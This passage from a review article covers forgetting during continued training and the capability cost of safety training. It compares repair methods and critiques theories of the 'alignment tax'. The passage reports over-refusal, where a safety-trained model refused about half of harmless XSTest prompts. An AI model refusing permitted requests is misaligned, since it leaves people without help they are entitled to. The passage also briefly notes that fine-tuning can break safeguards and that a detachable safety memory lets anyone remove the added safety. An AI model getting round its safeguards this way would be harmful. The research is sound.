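where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. Keeping D small therefore guarantees a small loss. Distance on the new task is a good substitute only if the prompts are similar, which may be why it predicted forgetting in some studies and not in others.

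CPO uses no old data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises later changes to them. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead left the final average at 56.2%, barely above GSPO, so CPO's benefit depends on which weights it protects. This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, where total weight movement predicted forgetting poorly, because the total doesn't show which weights moved. CPO's initial learning was only 0.3 points lower than GSPO's, so most of the forgetting under GSPO was incidental.

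*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in robot-control models when it combined RL, a large pretrained model, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Removing any one of the three led to catastrophic forgetting.

### Changing fewer weights or replaying the past

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used another way to limit which weights could change. They gave a language model a memory with a million slots, only a few of which it reads for each token. To teach the model a new fact, they updated only the 500 slots that it read heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary text. After 1,000 facts, its score on a separate set of questions had fallen by 11%, compared with 89% when they trained all the weights of an ordinary model and 71% when they used LoRA.

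The memory added about a billion parameters, so the model also had more capacity than the ordinary one. But updating every slot that the model read caused more forgetting than updating only the chosen slots, which shows that choosing them helped. Lin and colleagues call the trade-off between learning and forgetting "fundamental" because one can learn more by changing more weights and forget nothing by changing none. This trade-off applies within a single method, and their own results show that a different method can improve both learning and retention. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such memories to models that were already trained and also found minimal forgetting, though how much learning and retention conflicted depended on the task.

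Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, comes closest to joint training. In a simplified setting, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour. If a tenth of the examples are old, the model still produces the old behaviour a tenth of the time.

Language models can write their own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model first on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. Without replay, it lost each skill as it learned the next. When they had it write examples of the earlier tasks before each new one and trained it on those too, it forgot nothing. They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a language for designing computer chips. Penalizing changes to its predictions on text it had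 written itself removed nearly all the forgetting, and worked as well as using real text.

Replaying examples the model wrote itself failed in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, where fewer than a fifth of those examples were usable and many contained invented facts. A model can probably reproduce a general skill more reliably than exact details about thousands of people. When the original data are unavailable, a similar dataset may be enough. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined approximate replay with a KL penalty and cut forgetting more than sevenfold, while the models learned the new material as well as before.

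Replay also removed a trade-off between forgetting and training time. Marek and colleagues found that smaller training steps reduced forgetting, but the model needed proportionally more of them. With replay, the model forgot little even when it took large steps.

### When the network is full

Marek and colleagues also found a loss that replay could not prevent. They trained models with 6 million parameters on various mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving. No mixture made a model good at both languages. Each model was trained on both languages together, so the order of the tasks didn't cause the failure.

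They then fine-tuned two models of this size on Spanish, with a penalty to protect their English. One had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter and still had spare room, so its Spanish improved without harming its English. The other had been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. Larger models that had reached the same level before fine-tuning forgot less. The loss of English is therefore fundamental given the network's size and what it has already learned, but incidental if the developer can use a larger network. This matters in practice because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

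Making a network larger doesn't help when two tasks require different outputs for the same input, but giving it more information can. For example, task A might require 1 for (1, 0) while task B requires 0. If the developer adds a third input that is 0 for task A and 1 for task B, the weights (1, 0, −1) fit both. Without such a signal, the network has to give up one of the answers. Sometimes the developer wants this, as when a company has a new chief executive and the old name is no longer correct.

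Limited memory is harder to judge. A learner that keeps no record of an old task can't always tell which changes are safe, and no training method can remove that uncertainty. But a partial record can often prevent much of the forgetting. CPO kept only a list of important weights, and Marek and colleagues' models wrote their own examples. Most of the forgetting in these experiments was incidental, because the knowledge survived or another method preserved it. If an old skill disappears, a developer can first retrain briefly on part of the old task to see whether the knowledge is still there, then try joint training if the old data still exist.

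## Predicting which costs of safety training will last

Safety training further trains an already capable model, so some of the resulting loss in capability may be ordinary forgetting, which a better method can prevent. Some of the loss may last because harmful and useful work draw on the same skill. Developers would like to predict which abilities will suffer lasting losses, and several researchers have proposed relevant theories. A good theory has to fit the losses already measured, including how much of each loss disappeared when the method changed.

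### Early losses and repairs

In an early example, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that RLHF had lowered the scores of OpenAI's InstructGPT on some public language tests. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, they greatly reduced the drop by mixing some of the original pretraining into RLHF. Yong Lin and colleagues later compared several remedies and got the best trade-off by averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF. Neither method needed a larger model, which means that much of the original drop was incidental.

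Model size also mattered. In experiments by Bai, Jones and colleagues, RLHF lowered the test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. If the two kinds of training had simply contradicted each other, the larger models' scores would have fallen too.

### Reasoning lost to refusals

Later studies found bigger losses in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short stock thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning. In the table, AIME and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

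| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Each stage of training damaged what the previous stage had achieved. Reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers, and safety training then lowered the reasoning scores. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, cited in Chen and colleagues' paper on trade-offs in fine-tuning, had already found that fine-tuning can break a model's safeguards even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues showed that the size of that loss depends partly on when training stops. When a model gets worse at whichever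 ability it learned first, forgetting is a likely cause.

The loss from training on SafeChain is less certain than it looks in the table. AIME has only 30 questions, and the model went from 12 correct answers to 9. Those three questions account for nearly half of the seven-point fall in the average. Training another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain cut its GPQA score by eight points, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO-32B became worse at science without becoming safer, so its loss can't have been a trade-off for safety.

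Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off", but limited this claim to training in two separate stages. They tested two datasets and one training method.

### What the 2026 repairs left

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training damaged reasoning because the safety data was written in another model's style. They had the model restate each example in its own words, discarded failed attempts, and trained it on the results. In one experiment with 600 safety examples, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. This agrees with the finding that models forget less when they learn from their own answers.

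*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* changes the weight updates rather than the training data. The method uses small sets of general examples to estimate which weight changes would affect helpfulness and truthfulness, then removes those changes from every safety update. The paper tests it with SFT and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

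*Safin-1* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, froze the whole model and trained only a detachable memory, called the Safety State, which the model can use as it generates text. The paper compared this method with LoRA training on the same data.

The table gives test scores before safety training, after a standard method, and after the repair. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Repair and model | Test | Before | Standard method | Repair |
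|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B | Four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Projected updates, Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Projected updates, Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Safety State, Safin-1 4B | Four ability tests | 71.6 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Safety State, Safin-1 35B | Four ability tests | 82.1 | 79.4 | 78.6 |

Across three datasets, Xie and colleagues' rewriting still left reasoning scores 9 to 16 points below where they had started. But when they trained only a small set of added parameters on the rewritten data, average reasoning rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2, and the safety score went from 38.3 to 98.7. The whole loss was therefore avoidable on those reasoning tests, but they don't measure over-refusal. After ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, the model went from refusing none of the harmless XSTest prompts to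 refusing about half.

Projecting the updates protected mainly the abilities that the researchers had chosen to protect. With this method, Qwen scored slightly lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than it did with standard training. The directions to avoid also changed as the model learned. In the DPO experiments, the model's accuracy on short factual questions fell to 1.5% when the researchers never recomputed the projection, about the same as with no projection. Recomputing it every five steps kept accuracy at the original 3.3%.

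*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation for a related problem, the loss of safety during fine-tuning. It argues that projections protect a model only temporarily, because the curvature of the loss bends training back towards the sensitive directions. The paper calls the damage intrinsic to gradient-based fine-tuning, but also recommends methods that track the curvature. Its claim therefore assumes the current kind of method, and a better one might avoid the damage.

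The Safety State roughly halved the success rate of jailbreaks. It lowered average ability by 1.75 points in the smaller model and 3.43 in the larger, and slightly increased over-refusal in both. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, detaching the memory restores the original abilities in full. The drop in ability is therefore not due to lost knowledge, but anyone who can detach the memory can also remove the added safety.

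### Safety and ability as directions

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to predict which capability losses from safety training will remain, however good the training method becomes. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond roughly to directions in which these numbers can change. For example, pushing the numbers in one direction makes a model more likely to refuse requests. Young assumes that safety is one such direction and each ability is another.

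Safety training shifts the numbers by a limited amount, called the budget B. If α is the angle between the safety direction and an ability's direction, the largest possible safety gain S for a given change C in the ability is

S = C cos α + sin α × √(B² − C²).

Setting C to zero gives the most safety a developer can gain without affecting the ability. With a budget of 1, this is sin α, or √(1 − cos² α), where cos α measures how much the directions overlap. An overlap of 0.1 leaves 0.995 of the possible safety gain, and an overlap of 0.6 leaves 0.8. Even a fairly large overlap therefore reduces the safety gain only a little if training avoids the ability's direction.

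Young calls the squared overlap the "tax rate", so these two cases have rates of 0.01 and 0.36. The rate is 1 both at 180 degrees, where S = −C and any safety gain requires a loss of ability, and at zero degrees, where S = C and the two measures rise together. A rate of 1 is supposed to mean only the first.

| Overlap | Tax rate | Safety gain with ability unchanged | Change in ability when training maximises safety |
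|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.995 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.995 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Squaring removes the sign, so the tax rate can't distinguish conflict from synergy. With an overlap of 0.6, pursuing safety alone improves the ability, and holding the ability fixed wastes an opportunity. Young describes a "negative tax", in which improving an ability also improves safety, but the rate doesn't show when this happens. Reporting the overlap with its sign would fix this and give a better idea of the size of the loss, since an overlap of −0.1 can mean a loss of 0.1, ten times the tax rate.

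### The part that should shrink

Young splits the tax rate into two parts:

tax rate ≈ τ₀ + m/d.

The first part, τ₀, comes from overlaps that the data require. Young suggests that persuasive writing and manipulation both depend on modelling the reader's beliefs, and that advanced chemistry overlaps with knowing how to make dangerous compounds. A larger model would need the same knowledge, so τ₀ should last. It is the geometric version of the conflict over dual-use requests.

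The second part comes from crowding. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated directions can't all be at right angles. Two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, where d is the model's width, so this part is about the number of abilities unrelated to safety divided by d. With 100 such abilities, it is about 0.1 at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000. If the number of abilities grows as fast as the width, the total doesn't shrink, but the overlap with each ability still does.

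Crowding alone can't easily explain the measured losses. At a width of 4,096, a typical accidental overlap is only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Accidental overlaps should also be positive as often as negative, so safety training should slightly improve about half of the unrelated abilities. But in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, standard fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B lowered five of six general scores and left the sixth unchanged.

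The tax rate also doesn't capture the effect of the training data's wording. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut s1.1-7B's MATH500 score from 81.4% to 10.2%, while training on the rewritten version left it at 65.6%. The ability and the network were the same in both cases, so their overlap with safety should have been the same. The results probably differed because Young's formula describes the best possible training, while real training also pushes a model in directions unrelated to safety, such as toward another model's writing style. Much of the measured loss may come from that.

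### Plotting loss against model size

To sort the losses, Young proposes giving the same safety training to a family of models of increasing width and plotting the loss on each task. A loss that keeps shrinking is incidental and scaling will remove it, while one that levels off above zero comes from the data. Young expects the losses in arithmetic and translation to keep shrinking, and those in persuasive writing and chemistry to level off.

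No published study appears to have run this test. In October 2026, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* found no paper that directly measured how the burden of alignment changes with model size. Its own experiments measured the effort needed to reach a safety target, not the capability lost in reaching it.

Some existing results show what could go wrong with the test. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests its repair on three sizes of Qwen2.5. Without the repair, the models lost the following numbers of points on IFEval.

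| Model size | Loss with SFT | Loss with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 3 billion | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 billion | 7.0 | 1.1 |

With DPO, the loss shrinks, as Young's theory predicts for an incidental loss, but with SFT, the largest model loses the most. A property of the data can't explain this difference, because the task and the models are the same. SFT also raised the three models' safety scores on StrongREJECT, a test with harmful requests, by 48, 26 and 46 points, so their losses did not come with equal gains in safety.

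Whether a loss grows with model size can depend on how it is measured. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the loss from SFT grew with model size, from 0.6 points to 1.1 and then 2.5. But the larger models also had more correct answers before SFT, and as a share of those answers, the loss was 87%, 75% and 76%.

The protocol in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* would avoid some of these problems. It compares models at a fixed level of safety, counts gains in ability as well as losses, and uses at least five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range. A test of Young's theory would also have to record width separately from parameter count. The larger Safin-1, for instance, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, so its 35 billion parameters don't make it correspondingly wide.

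*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared reasoning and truthfulness scores across 63 base models. In the Pythia family, higher reasoning scores went with lower truthfulness scores up to about 3.5 billion parameters. In larger models of several other families, the two scores rose together. Amin calls the first pattern an alignment tax, but these models had received no safety training, so the comparison can't show how safety training affects capability.

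Dividing the reasoning and truthfulness scores by the model's width turned the negative correlation between them positive in all five model families that Amin tested. Amin warns that the division can produce this result by itself. Suppose reasoning rises from 30 to 50 and truthfulness falls from 40 to 36 while the width quadruples. With the smaller model's width set to 1, the divided reasoning score falls from 30 to 12.5 and the divided truthfulness score falls from 40 to 9, so the two seem to move together.

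### Conflicts in the training data

Chen and colleagues looked for conflict in the training data instead of the network. Their upper bound on lost capability is zero when the safety prompts and the task prompts don't overlap.

The theorem suggests that the loss Huang and colleagues found came from the order of training. They trained on one set of data and then the other, whereas the theorem concerns training on both together. Harmful questions and mathematics problems are different prompts, so the two sets of answers don't contradict each other. If a network is flexible enough and training finds the best solution, it can learn the refusals without getting worse at the mathematics problems in its data. However, real training may miss the best solution, and the theorem doesn't cover new problems.

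Chen and colleagues also analysed a method that uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model. Their bound has the form

safety loss after fine-tuning ≤ safety loss before + L × ε,

where L is the steepest rate at which safety can worsen nearby. If L is 2 and ε is 0.1, the safety loss can grow by at most 0.2, but it may not grow at all. In their experiments, this method limited learning of the new task more than mixing in alignment data did.

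Those experiments used general instructions instead of safety examples, but like Xie and colleagues' experiments, they suggest that part of the cost depends on the source of the answers. With identical prompts, substitute alignment data preserved the original alignment better when GPT-4, which had written the original answers, also wrote the substitute answers than when an older model wrote them.

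### Counting safe policies

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the more pessimistic argument that training has almost no chance of finding a safe system. The argument rests partly on counting policies, meaning rules that assign an output to every input. With m yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, there are 2^(2^m) policies. If only one is safe, its share is 1 in 65,536 for four inputs and 1 in 2^1,024 for ten.

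The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to any other single rule. Only one of the 2^1,024 policies on ten binary digits correctly says whether the number is odd. A program can follow it by looking at the last digit, and a simple network can learn it from a modest number of examples. What matters is

chance of a safe result = sum, over all safe policies, of the chance that training produces each one.

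The chance that training produces a safe policy equals the share of safe policies only if training picks policies at random, which it is designed not to do. In Yao's own example, the safe policy always outputs zero, which is among the easiest policies for a network to learn.

Yao also claims that the robustly safe settings of a neural network's weights have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all settings. In the proof sketch, Yao observes that the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is thin and that a small change can cross it. But the region inside a thin boundary need not be thin, just as an island has area even though its coastline has none. A network that refuses every request by a wide margin will still refuse after any small enough change to its weights. If refusing counts as safe, the safe settings take up some volume. Yao also claims that training will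 almost never reach a safe setting, but this depends on the safe set being thin.

A simulation in the same paper found that 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Yao presents this as support for the theory, but random sampling would almost never hit a set with measure zero. The simulation doesn't refute the theorem directly, because linear policies are much simpler than neural networks and a 1% limit is looser than the theorem's standard of safety.

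Training can do far better than random sampling. After training on 1,000 examples, the share of harmful answers from Huang and colleagues' model fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. That was on a fixed list of questions, however, and Yao thinks society will demand a failure rate of one in a billion from powerful systems. To be 95% confident of such a rate, a tester would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. This is a serious difficulty for proving that a system is safe, but it doesn't depend on how many unsafe policies exist.

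Yao claims that changes which improve capability generally worsen safety, arguing informally that capability rewards broad patterns while safety requires exceptions to them. Researchers could test this by measuring whether capability updates and safety updates overlap positively or negatively. The projection experiments already give some indirect evidence. If safety updates worked mainly by opposing general abilities, removing the part that overlaps with those abilities should have removed most of the safety gain. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 97.1 on StrongREJECT with the projection and 95.5 without it, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.5 with it and 99.9 without. The projection removed only two directions, so safety may still conflict with other abilities, but it did not depend much on opposing those two.
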